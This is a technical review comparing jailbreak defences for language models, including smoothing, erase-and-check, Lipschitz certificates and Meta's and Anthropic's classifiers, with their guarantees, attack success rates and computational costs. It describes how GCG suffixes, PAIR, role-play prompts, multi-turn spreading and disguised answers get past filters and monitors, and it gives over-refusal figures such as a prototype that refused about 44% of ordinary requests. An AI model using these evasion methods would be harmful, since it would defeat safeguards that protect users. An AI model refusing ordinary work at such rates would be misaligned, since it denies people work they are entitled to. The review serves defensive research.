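SmoothLLM took roughly 3.5 to 4.5 seconds per prompt on the graphics processors of the time. Going from two copies of the prompt to ten meant generating five times as many answers, but because they were batched, this added only about half a second for Vicuna.

Robey and colleagues argue that the defence takes little computation compared with the attack. GCG runs for 500 steps and tries 512 candidates at each, which makes 256,000 queries for one suffix, while the defence needs at most about 20. They put the difference at five to six orders of magnitude, but their figures give four to five. The attack uses 12,800 times as many queries if the defence needs 20, and 128,000 times as many if it needs two. The difference in time is smaller still, with a ratio of about 1,300. On the same processor, generating a suffix takes about 90 minutes and defending a Vicuna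 prompt takes four seconds.

The larger problem is that this compares one attack with one defended prompt. The attacker runs one search per suffix, whereas the defender runs extra queries on every request, and nearly all requests are harmless. With ten copies, each request needs nine extra answers, so about 28,000 requests use as many extra queries as one GCG search. A service with a million requests a day would run the equivalent of 35 searches daily. Even that understates the defender's computation, because a GCG query only scores a candidate suffix and a defended query generates a whole answer. If the scored texts average 56 tokens, and a request has 36 tokens in the prompt and 200 in the answer, the daily total in tokens is closer to 150 searches.

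Attackers can also share suffixes. When the researchers sent suffixes optimised on Vicuna to other companies' models, 29% worked on GPT-3.5 and 25% on PaLM-2, though only 6% worked on GPT-4 and under 2% on two Claude models. An attacker can therefore run the search on their own machine and reuse the resulting suffixes in many requests to several targets.

The transferred suffixes did fail against SmoothLLM in these tests, which counts in its favour, because a suffix that fails is useless however often somebody reuses it. The relevant measure is how much effort it takes to find an attack that works against the defended system. Nobody has established this for GCG. Robey and colleagues attacked an approximation of SmoothLLM that GCG can optimise against, and the resulting suffixes were no stronger than the ordinary ones, but a better approximation might produce stronger ones. PAIR takes little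 effort. Its designers say it needs about twenty queries, and it still succeeded on nearly half the requests to the defended Vicuna.

The keyword judge usually needs only the opening words of an answer, so a defender who relies on it could use fewer tokens. If the model stops after 20 tokens on each copy and then finishes only the answer it will return, ten copies take about 740 tokens instead of 2,360. An undefended model uses 236, so the defence still takes roughly three times as many. The risk is that an answer may begin with an apology and then give the harmful content anyway.

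### Allowing for suffixes that sometimes survive

Under the probabilistic assumption in the November 2025 paper *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, a suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, when a random alteration changes at least k of its characters, the attack still succeeds with probability at most ε. Ignoring the small chance that a replacement equals the original character, the probability that one copy defeats the attack is then at least

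α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(X ≥ k).

This version uses the correct hypergeometric formula, and the calculation for the vote stays the same. Setting ε to zero recovers the original result.

The looser assumption responds to measurements with 500 harmful prompts on Llama 2 and Vicuna. If every suffix failed after the same number of changes, the success rate would drop to zero at that number. Instead, it declined gradually along a curve. For GCG on Llama 2 with random swaps, the fitted success rate after i changes was

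0.292 × e^(−0.376i) + 0.013.

The attack's fitted success rate is about 15% after two character changes, 6% after five and 2% after ten, and it never falls below 1.3%. One explanation is that the attack depends on a few critical characters. The fitted rate of decline would follow if each change had about a 31% chance of hitting one. PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly and levelled off higher, as one would expect of an attack that works through the meaning of the text.

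In the paper's example, an organisation wants at least a 95% chance of stopping a GCG attack on Llama 2. It accepts ε = 0.05, and the fitted curve drops below that level at six changes, so k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, the suffix has 100, and the defence changes 24. The paper concludes that ten copies are typically enough.

Far fewer would do. At least six of the 24 changes land in the suffix with probability 0.978, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929. The vote's success probability is then:

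| Copies | Success probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% |
| 2 | 99.5% |
| 3 | 98.6% |
| 10 | 99.998% |

Two copies do better than three because a tie counts as a refusal, so one refusal out of two is enough. The paper also gives a less cautious bound, which allows some chance that fewer than six changes in the suffix will stop the attack. Under that bound, a single damaged copy with no vote would reach 94.96%.

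A better reason to use ten copies is that attackers can resubmit a prompt. Over 100 submissions, an attacker has about a 40% chance of getting past a two-copy vote at least once, but only about a 0.2% chance against ten copies.

These figures hold only if ε applies to the suffix the attacker sends, and the measurements don't establish that. The curve is an average over many suffixes, so it could look the same if every suffix had a sharp breaking point and the breaking points differed. It rules out a single k for all suffixes but doesn't show how any one suffix behaves. An average of 5% could also mean that 95% of suffixes always fail after six changes and the other 5% always survive. Adding copies wouldn't help against the suffixes that survive, and an attacker would look for those.

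The chosen ε is probably too low as well. The fitted curve starts at about 31% with no changes, which suggests that more than two-thirds of the suffixes failed even when unaltered. Among those that worked, the share surviving six changes would be nearer 14% than 4%. Two copies would still reach about 97% if the 14% applied equally to every suffix.

### Damaging a prompt and then repairing it

SmoothLLM loses accuracy partly because garbled prompts are unlike anything in the protected model's training data. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step. The defence damages each copy of the prompt by changing characters or words, then rewrites it with one of seven operations, such as correcting the spelling, paraphrasing or summarising. The protected model answers the rewritten copies, and a majority vote decides whether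 to comply.

If the vote across the copies is to refuse, the defence returns one of the refusals. If the vote is to comply, the published formula returns the model's answer to the original question without the attack. A deployed system doesn't have that question, so it would have to answer the prompt as received. If the vote to comply is wrong, the model receives the whole attack.

The guarantee again concerns α, the probability that a single copy leads to a refusal. If

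α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)),

the vote refuses with probability at least 1 − ε. Here ε is the chance that the vote fails, unlike in the previous certificate. The inequality comes from Hoeffding's bound, a general limit on how far an average of independent results can stray from its expected value.

The bound that Lin and colleagues call tight requires a much higher α than the exact binomial calculation does. For a 95% guarantee with ten copies, their condition requires α to be at least 0.89, while 0.70 is enough by the exact calculation. With two copies, their condition requires an α above 1, which is impossible, so the theorem gives no 95% guarantee for the two-copy version they also test. The exact calculation does give that guarantee if α is at least 0.78.

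To connect α with the amount of damage q, Lin and colleagues assume that the refusal probability grows by at least L for each unit of damage. They call L a Lipschitz constant, though that term normally means the maximum rate at which a function can change, and L here is a minimum rate. Like k-instability, this assumption is that damage reliably breaks attacks. They don't measure L, so the guarantee gives no number for any particular model or attack.

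The results are better than SmoothLLM's in the same tests. The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench requests and accuracy on an instruction-following test. The AutoDAN-Turbo attack combines several jailbreak strategies.

| Model and defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, none | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Vicuna, SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
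| Vicuna, disrupt and rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5, none | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5, SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5, disrupt and rectify | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 58.0% |

The repair step recovers nearly all the lost accuracy. Erase-and-check had the lowest PAIR attack success rate on Vicuna, at 6%, but it halved instruction following to 19.3%. That drop fits the concern that it would raise many more false alarms on ordinary prompts longer than those in its original tests.

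Part of the improvement comes from a small network that chooses the rewriting operation for each prompt. Lin and colleagues trained it by rewarding refusals of jailbreak prompts and good answers to harmless ones. When they picked the operation at random, PAIR's success rate on Vicuna rose from 20% to 36%. The trained version may therefore do less well against attacks unlike those in its training. When they let PAIR optimise its prompts against the defended system, its success rate rose only slightly, from 20% to 22% on Vicuna and from 12% to 16% on GPT-3.5.

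Each prompt needs N rewrites and N answers, plus one more answer if the vote is to comply. If a language model writes every rewrite, with 36 tokens per rewrite and 200 per answer, ten copies take 2,380 forward passes. A harmless prompt takes 2,581 because of the extra answer, compared with 201 without the defence. The measured times show a similar ratio, with 7.7 seconds for ten copies and 0.7 without the defence. Lin and colleagues call the overhead insignificant, which is hard to accept for an elevenfold increase. Two copies took 1.6 seconds and still kept GCG's success rate at 1% or less on the model they timed.

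### Jailbreaks written in ordinary language

All these guarantees apply to attacks that stop working when their text is damaged. In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit of six defences against jailbreaks that do not have this weakness. They collected 100 fluent prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Most of the prompts used role-play, invented personas or hypothetical scenarios. Including a separate set of multi-turn conversations, the study produced 13,800 records.

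The table shows how often the single-turn attacks succeeded. Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill them in. Semantic smoothing paraphrases or otherwise rewrites the prompt. Both then take a vote over seven copies.

| Defence | Average of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Highest of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 24% | 56% | 0% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 38% | 49% | 4% |
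| Erase-and-check | 13.2% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.7% | 36% | 28% | 0% |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% | 1.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% | 11% | 52% | 5% |

No defence helped consistently, and the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of defence. The sixth defence was a monitor that reads a conversation after each turn. In its test, harmful requests spread over four turns succeeded in 42% of 6,000 conversations, and the monitor raised an alarm for only 12% of the successful attacks.

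Pratap and colleagues emphasise Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM, and suggest that random characters weaken the model's recognition of harmful requests. The SmoothLLM proof does not account for this effect, which would matter if it were real. But the evidence is thin, because the difference has a p-value of about 0.03 and the table of results contains 30 combinations of model and defence. One or two would reach that level by chance.

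Other results suggest that the measurements are noisy. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, so it can't make a model answer something it would otherwise refuse. Yet the attack success rate on DeepSeek-r1 rose from zero without a defence to 11% with erase-and-check. Unless the implementation did more than block prompts, that increase must come from randomness in the answers or the judging. It is almost as large as the increase on Phi-4.

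For erase-and-check, the researchers removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the tokens from the end of each prompt, up to 198 tokens on average. The attack success rate was 13.16% at all three depths, and the filter gave the same verdict on every shortened version of a given prompt. This would be expected if the harmful meaning runs through the whole text or sits near the beginning, because erasing the end would then never leave a plain request that the filter recognises.

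The audit's account of these results is inconsistent with the rule of erase-and-check, which blocks a prompt if the filter labels even one shortened version unsafe. In 283 of 1,800 records, the filter labelled every shortened version unsafe, so the defence should have blocked all 283, but Pratap and colleagues count 91 of them as jailbreaks that it missed. Either the implementation used a different rule or the labels mean something else. This might affect the success rate of 13.16%, but it doesn't affect the finding that depth made no difference.

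The study has other limits. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so only Phi-4 and Granite could show an improvement. The prompts were already public and nobody had adapted them to a defence, so a determined attacker could do better. The researchers didn't measure how often most of the defences refused harmless requests. An automated judge labelled the answers, and people checked a sample.

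Pratap and colleagues show that someone can leave the certified set with prompts copied from public websites, without running any optimisation. This does not refute any theorem, because, as they acknowledge, the guarantees are conditional and were never stated to cover these prompts.

Erase-and-check in insertion mode could in principle cover a framing placed in front of an intact request, but it would need too many checks to be practical for prompts as long as those in the audit, which averaged roughly 400 tokens. Allowing for a 300-token framing in a 396-token prompt would take 73,951 checks.

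## Certificates that need only one pass

Smoothing and erase-and-check need many passes because their proofs treat the filter as a black box. A developer who has the weights can sometimes use them to calculate the most any edit could change the filter's score. One forward pass then gives both the verdict and the certificate.

### From a margin to a radius

Suppose a filter gives each text a score for "harmful" and a score for "safe". Let g(x) be the margin, the first score minus the second. A Lipschitz constant for text is a number G such that, for all texts x and x′,

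|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ G × (edit distance between x and x′).

So no single edit changes the margin by more than G. Lipschitz constants normally describe functions of vectors, but the definition also applies to text because edit distance satisfies the axioms of a distance, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains.

If the filter flags x, the margin after d edits is at least g(x) − dG, so the certified radius is the largest whole number d for which dG is below g(x). For example, if G = 1 and a prompt scores 3.1 for "harmful" and 0.5 for "safe", its margin is 2.6. The certified radius is 2, because two edits leave a margin of at least 0.6 but three could reduce it to −0.4.

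*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows that Gaussian smoothing relies on the same principle. Averaging over noise with standard deviation σ gives any classifier a known Lipschitz constant of 1/σ when the average score is measured on the Φ⁻¹ scale. The defender has to estimate that average by sampling. A network designed to have a known constant needs no averaging, so its score takes one pass.

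Overestimating G only makes the radius smaller, but underestimating it invalidates the certificate. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of a published image certifier, which found exploitable errors in its code. They also warn that the power method, a common way of calculating a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the radius too large.

### LipsLev

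Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, built a text classifier of this kind, called LipsLev. Levenshtein distance is another name for edit distance, which they count in characters. The classifier has four steps:

1. Replace each character with its embedding, a list of 150 numbers.
2. Slide a window of five or ten characters along the text. For each position of the window, compute 100 weighted sums and set the negative ones to zero. This is a convolutional layer.
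3. Add up the results over all positions.
4. Compute a score for each class as a weighted sum of these totals.

Each step can amplify a change by only a limited factor. Replacing one character moves one embedding by at most the largest distance between any two embeddings. The character appears once in each of the window's ten places, so the totals move by at most that distance multiplied by the combined size of the weights at those places. Setting negative numbers to zero never increases a difference. The last step multiplies the change by the size of the difference between the two classes' weights. The product of these factors is G.

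Ordinary training makes G far too large. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the trained model reached 87.2% accuracy, but its G was 129 and no sentence received a certificate for even one edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's factor throughout training, which keeps G at or below 1. Accuracy on the same validation sentences fell to 66.6%, compared with 55.7% for always guessing the more common class, and 7.2% of the sentences were both classified correctly and certified against one edit.

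Insertions are harder to bound than replacements, because they move some characters by one place in every window that spans the insertion point. The published theorem uses the same G for both. Its argument holds for replacements, but the bound is wrong for insertions in some networks. Take two characters with embeddings 0 and 1, and a window of twelve places whose weights alternate between 1 and −1. According to the theorem, one edit can change the total by at most 12. But in a long text that alternates between the two characters, inserting an extra 0 in the middle lowers the total by 15. A slightly more complex example exceeds the theorem's limit with a window of ten, the width that LipsLev uses for news texts. A corrected G for insertions and deletions would be larger, so some of the certificates below would shrink.

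For each dataset, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained three versions that measure the size of vectors differently. The table gives the published results for the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. The third column comes from trying every possible single edit.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Correct under every single edit | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
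| News topic (AG-News) | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| Film review sentences (SST-2) | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 5.90% |
| Fake news | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 75.33% |

On AG-News, the classifier withstands any one-character edit on 62% of the texts, but the bound proves this for only 39%, because multiplying the worst case of each step overstates what one edit can do. The fake-news articles are much longer, so one character matters less, though that test used only 50 of them. Adding convolutional layers lowered both clean and certified accuracy.

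Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that LipsLev is four orders of magnitude faster than earlier verifiers on AG-News. For the version in the table, trying every edit takes 29 seconds per text and LipsLev takes 0.0097 seconds, a ratio of about 3,000. For the other two versions, the ratio is about 11,000. Trying every edit takes up to 85,686 runs per text, even when only one edit is allowed.

Compared with smoothing, LipsLev saves thousands of passes but loses a lot of accuracy. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied RS-Del, a smoothing method, to the same AG-News network, it certified only 4.6% of the texts against one edit and took 1.7 seconds per text. But that network had not been trained on texts with 90% of their characters deleted. CERT-ED's RoBERTa model, which had that training, reached 93.3% accuracy on AG-News with a median certified radius of two words. One character edit changes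 at most two words, so those certificates cover any single character edit on about half the texts.

This is a poor trade for a safety filter. Harmful requests in AdvBench are shorter than most news items, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues found shorter texts harder to certify. A 20-token suffix also adds perhaps 80 characters, so the margin would have to exceed 80 times G.

### Intervals for word substitutions

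Interval bound propagation, an older method that uses the network's weights, suits cases where attackers can only replace words with synonyms from a fixed list. The defender finds the lowest and highest value that each number in a word's embedding takes across its synonyms, then carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. For example, if a score is 2a − 3b, with a between −0.1 and 0.5 and b between 0 and 1, the score lies between −3.2 and 1.0. The verdict is certified if the final range for the margin stays above zero. This takes one pass, which carries two numbers in place of each one.

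The method needs a text of fixed length, so it doesn't cover attacks that add suffixes or insertions. It also needs short synonym lists. If the attacker can replace any word with any other, the ranges cover every sentence of the same length, and the defender can't prove anything useful. Synonym lists don't cover GCG's suffixes either, because GCG chooses arbitrary tokens.

The ranges are also too wide, because the method ignores relationships between numbers. If a lies between 0 and 1, the interval for a − a runs from −1 to 1, although the answer is always zero. The same problem arises in attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token collect information from others. A token's embedding determines both how much attention it receives and what it contributes. Suppose one synonym receives a weight of 0.9 and contributes 0, while another receives 0.1 and contributes 1. The true result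 is either 0 or 0.1, but the interval method combines the higher weight with the higher contribution and allows a result as high as 0.9. The next layer starts from this inflated range, so the excess compounds from layer to layer.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, analyses why bounding one operation at a time gives loose bounds. This approach adds up every operation's worst case, even if no single input could cause them all. In one calculation inside GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, it overstates part of the possible change by a factor of 767.

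Ataei also proves that the exact worst case is quick to compute for a single attention head when the possible substitutions are listed. Heads are the units that do the collecting, and GPT-2 small has 144 of them in 12 layers. Heads in later layers take in the outputs of earlier layers, which can vary over continuous ranges rather than a list of words, and finding the exact worst case over boxes of such values is NP-hard even with two tokens. Ataei's approximate method gave tighter bounds than a standard one on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty, but its main step took a median of 382 seconds for one head with 13 tokens.

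### Whether either method reaches transformers

Standard attention has no Lipschitz constant. It multiplies tokens' vectors together, so the effect of changing one vector grows with the size of another, and no single limit on that effect holds for all inputs. A fixed vocabulary and a maximum length make the largest possible effect finite, but it can still be very large.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the architecture and trained transformers of up to 145 million parameters with a known Lipschitz bound. With a bound below 10, the largest model predicted 21% of tokens in internet text correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model's accuracy, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264. Dividing any realistic margin by that number gives a certified radius of effectively zero. The bound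 is probably far above the model's real sensitivity, because the model's internal values stayed small in practice. It also applies to changes in vectors, so a defender would still have to convert it into a bound on text edits.

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) gives a tighter bound on how sensitive attention is near a given input. The bound is less useful for text, because replacing a token jumps from one embedding to another, and the bound would have to hold everywhere between the two.

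Tokenisation is another obstacle. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that transformers usually read tokens made of several characters, so a certificate for character edits would also have to account for how an edit changes the tokens. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, though that comparison mostly concerns images. Neither method yet provides the kind of certified filter a chat service would use.

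### Scoring every prefix at once

A transformer filter that processes tokens from left to right can certify a prompt against suffix attacks in one pass, without any bound on its sensitivity. In suffix mode, erase-and-check examines only prefixes of the received prompt, and the filter has already processed all of them by the time it reaches the end.

Most language models that generate text have this property, called causal attention. In the equations that Ataei gives for GPT-2, the token at position i collects information only from positions up to i. Its first internal state depends on the token itself and its position. Each layer then combines this state with those of earlier tokens, which in turn depend only on tokens before them. The remaining operations treat each position separately. So the final state at position i, written h_i, is the same whether the text stops there or continues:

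h_i(x₁, …, x_n) = h_i(x₁, …, x_i).

Let s be the scoring head, the small final step that turns a state into a score. If the filter normally applies s to the last state of a text, then s(h_i) is the score it would give to the first i tokens alone. Erase-and-check with a budget of d flags a prompt when

max s(h_i) ≥ τ, over i from n − d to n.

The filter takes one pass and d + 1 applications of the head, which need very little computation. If the attacker adds a suffix α to a request P, the state at the last token of P doesn't change. A filter that flags P therefore also flags P + α, which is the original theorem. Rounding can make the state differ slightly with and without α, so a request that scores almost exactly at the threshold isn't strictly covered.

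The derivation depends on several conditions:

- **Every layer must read from left to right.** DistilBERT and RoBERTa read in both directions, so an added suffix changes the states of all earlier tokens.
- **The filter must be able to score the text at every position.** A head that only works after an end-of-text marker doesn't qualify, because each prefix would need its own marker.
- **No instructions may follow the prompt.** Instructions before it are fine, because every prefix shares them.

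Training also matters, though the proof doesn't depend on it. The head has to recognise a complete harmful request wherever it ends and let through the unfinished beginnings of harmless ones, such as "How do I kill" in "How do I kill a stuck process on Linux?" With a causal filter, one pass over a safe prompt provides a training example at every position.

Raising the budget to cover longer suffixes needs no further passes. Scoring all n positions would certify against suffixes of any length, so false alarms become the main limit on the budget, because a long, harmless document can have an opening that looks dangerous on its own. Chen and colleagues' objection to large suffix radii also applies, since a long ending can legitimately change the request.

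### Reusing computation when the conditions fail

A chat model used as a filter usually needs some text after the prompt, such as a marker that ends the user's turn or the question "Is this request harmful?" This closing text has to follow each prefix separately, so one pass is no longer enough. The defender can still process the prompt once and store the intermediate results that later tokens depend on, known as the key-value cache. Each of the d + 1 checks then starts from the stored results for its prefix and processes only the closing text.

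The table shows how many tokens the filter processes for a suffix budget of 20, excluding any instructions before the prompt and any written reply.

| Arrangement | 36-token prompt | 1,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 21 separate passes, no closing text | 546 | 20,790 |
| One pass, score at every position | 36 | 1,000 |
| 21 separate passes, 30-token closing text | 1,176 | 21,420 |
| Stored results, 30-token closing text | 666 | 1,630 |

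Storage saves 43% of the tokens for the short prompt and 92% for the long one. For a short prompt, most of the remaining tokens are the closing text. Moving the instructions to the front and leaving only a five-token marker at the end would reduce the 666 tokens to 141. If the filter writes out its verdict, each check also needs a pass for every token of the reply, and storing the prompt doesn't remove those passes.

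### Insertions and random masking

The one-pass method protects only against text added after the request. A single junk token before the request changes the state of every token that follows, so no position has the state it would have had in the original request. When insertion mode erases a block, the context of every later token changes, so the filter has to process those tokens again.

The checks can still reuse stored results for the tokens before the block, which saves about half the work on average. For a 50-token prompt and blocks of up to 20 tokens, the 811 checks contain 32,710 tokens in total. Reuse reduces the number processed to 16,380, compared with 50 for one pass over the prompt.

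Random masking allows even less reuse of the original prompt's results. The first hidden token changes all later states, and at a masking rate of 0.9 the first token of the prompt is hidden in 90% of the copies. Copies that begin with the same pattern can share the computation for that part, which helps with short prompts. But among a thousand copies of a long prompt, nearly all the patterns differ within the first few dozen tokens, and from there each copy needs its own computation.

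## Single-pass input classifiers and the cost comparison

Meta and Anthropic have both described filters for protecting chat models, none of which has a certificate. The simplest kind is a single-pass input classifier, which reads the prompt and returns a score. A certified defence can contain the same network, but a single-pass classifier runs it only once, on the prompt as received, and the defender acts on that one result.

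### How a single-pass classifier works

A developer usually fine-tunes a pretrained language model on prompts labelled harmful or harmless. After one forward pass on a prompt x, a small scoring head turns the network's internal state into a number, s(x). The defence flags the prompt if s(x) is at least a threshold t. To choose t, the developer runs the classifier on labelled prompts and adjusts the threshold until the false-alarm rate is acceptable.

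The resulting assurance is statistical. A recall of 97.5% at a false-alarm rate of 1% means the classifier caught 97.5% of the malicious prompts in a test set and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. The rates will be similar for new prompts that resemble the test prompts, but an attacker looks for prompts that don't. A high score for x also doesn't limit how low the score can be for a prompt that differs from x by one token.

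Even a 1% false-alarm rate is too high for most services. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a million prompts contain 1,000 attacks, and this classifier catches 975 of them. It also flags 9,990 harmless prompts, so 91% of its alarms are false.

### Meta's classifiers

Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* describes two input classifiers, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. At a 1% false-alarm rate on English prompts, the larger one caught 97.5% of attacks in Meta's private test set and the smaller one caught 88.7%. The previous version, which was as large as the 86-million-parameter model, caught only 21.2%. The two versions differ much less in the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, which was 98.7% for the old version and 99.8% for the new one. That measure averages over all thresholds, so it can be high even when a classifier performs poorly at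 the strict thresholds a service needs.

Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect explicit attempts to override a model's earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. Dangerous requests that contain no such attempt are outside its scope. Its recall therefore cannot be compared with the certified accuracies of erase-and-check, which are for detecting harmful content.

The classifier reads at most 512 tokens at a time. Meta advises developers to split longer prompts and scan the segments in parallel, but this approach could miss an attack that looks suspicious only as a whole. Meta also warns that attackers may develop methods to bypass the classifier. Meta tells developers who use the earlier version to move to this one.

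Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* describes a much larger filter, with 12 billion parameters, that can check either a prompt or a model's answer for 14 categories of harmful content. It writes its verdict as text, so it needs one pass over the input and another for each token of the verdict. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* calls it the company's latest safeguard model.

Meta's published detection rates for Llama Guard 4 come from checking answers rather than prompts. NVIDIA's copy of the model card gives a recall of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 11% on an in-house test set, and Hugging Face lists the same figures under English text. The combined accuracy score on the card implies that only a little over half of the flagged answers were unsafe. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer borderline answers than a safety test set, so a service might see a lower false-alarm rate.

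### Anthropic's first system

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters that Anthropic trained on synthetic data. A language model wrote the harmful and harmless examples by following a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The first filter is a single-pass input classifier. The second scores the protected model's answer after every token and can stop it partway through.

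In a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the system, about 14% of attacks succeeded when the model had only its own safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both filters reduced it to 0.5%, so the input classifier accounted for most of the improvement. However, these people were attacking a system with both filters, and someone facing only the input classifier might find better attacks.

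The best-known results come from two different versions of the system:

| | Red-teamed prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Filters built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Main test | About 4,700 hours of human attacks | Automated attacks |
| Result | No report answered all ten test questions | Over 95% of attacks blocked |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters |
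| Extra cost | Not given | 23.7% |

The prototype had the strongest test, with 183 active participants and prizes of up to $15,000, but it refused far too many ordinary requests to be usable. The later version was practical, but Sharma and colleagues didn't put it through the same human testing. Its refusal figure represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations.

The participants were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. None of the 113 reports in the study contained one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* states that a bug-bounty programme for the first-generation system did find one.

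Sharma and colleagues calculated the 23.7% overhead by multiplying token counts by Anthropic's prices for each model, so it is a ratio of prices, not a measurement of computation. In their sample of real traffic, the average input had 19,323 tokens and the average answer had 607. The input classifier therefore read 97% of the tokens the two filters processed, and accounted for about 23 of the 23.7 percentage points.

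### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report two weaknesses in filtering the prompt and the answer separately. An attacker can scatter a request across harmless-looking pieces of a long prompt, or have the model disguise its answer so that it makes sense only when read with the prompt. The team therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together.

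The final system adds an activation probe, which computes a weighted sum of the protected model's internal states. The model has already computed those states, so the probe needs almost no extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. If the probe's score is high, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the defence combines the two scores.

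Neither part is an input-only classifier, so these results don't show how much protection a defender gets from reading the prompt alone. The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious vulnerability is an attack that, on more than five of eight questions, extracted at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computation | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused |
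|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 in the last row is relative to the system in the first row. Anthropic puts the overhead relative to the protected model at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This is consistent with the earlier figure, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

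Anthropic describes the new refusal rate as 87% lower than the original system's, comparing 0.05% with 0.38%. The newer paper supports a smaller improvement. In that paper, Anthropic's updated version of the separate classifiers refused 0.073% of traffic, and two of the alternatives refused less than the final system.

No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. It also had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, but a single vulnerability is weak evidence for a ranking. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The protected models also differed, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and the payments for some of the tests.

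### Comparing the computation

Cunningham and colleagues use a standard approximation for the computation in a network: two operations per parameter for each token. This makes it possible to compare all the defences on one request. Suppose the protected model has 70 billion parameters, the prompt has 200 tokens and the answer has 500. Without a defence, the request takes

2 × 70 billion × 700 = 98 trillion operations.

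A filter with 8 billion parameters uses 3.2 trillion operations to process the prompt once, or 3.3% of that total. Erase-and-check in suffix mode with a budget of 20 requires the filter to process 21 texts of 180 to 200 tokens, or 3,990 tokens in all. In insertion mode, the filter must process 3,811 texts containing 722,860 tokens.

The table gives the extra computation relative to the undefended request. The filters have 8 billion parameters unless otherwise stated. The fourth column repeats the calculation for a 19,300-token prompt and a 600-token answer, close to the averages in Anthropic's traffic sample.

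| Defence | Extra tokens processed | Extra computation, short prompt | Extra computation, long prompt | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 86 million parameters | 200 | 0.035% | 0.12% | None |
| Classifier, 8 billion parameters | 200 | 3.3% | 11% | None |
| Left-to-right filter, scores every prefix | 200 | 3.3% | 11% | Suffixes of up to 20 tokens |
| Suffix erasure, separate passes | 3,990 | 65% | 2.3 times | Suffixes of up to 20 tokens |
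| SmoothLLM, ten copies | 6,300 | 9 times | 9 times | Only suffixes assumed to be fragile |
| Smoothed filter, 1,000 masked copies | 200,000 | 33 times | 111 times | A limited number of substitutions |
| Insertion erasure, budget 20 | 722,860 | 118 times | 43,000 times | One added block of up to 20 tokens |

The erasure and prefix guarantees apply to requests that the filter recognises as harmful when no attack is added. The second column gives counts for the short prompt. SmoothLLM's tokens go through the protected model, so each one costs nearly nine times as much as a token in the 8-billion-parameter filter.

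A plain classifier's relative overhead depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. The classifier reads only the prompt, so its overhead approaches 8/70, or 11.4%, when the prompt makes up nearly all the tokens. If the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, the classifier's overhead on a short prompt falls to 0.4%, and insertion erasure falls from 118 times to about 14 times. SmoothLLM stays at nine times because it repeats the reasoning too.

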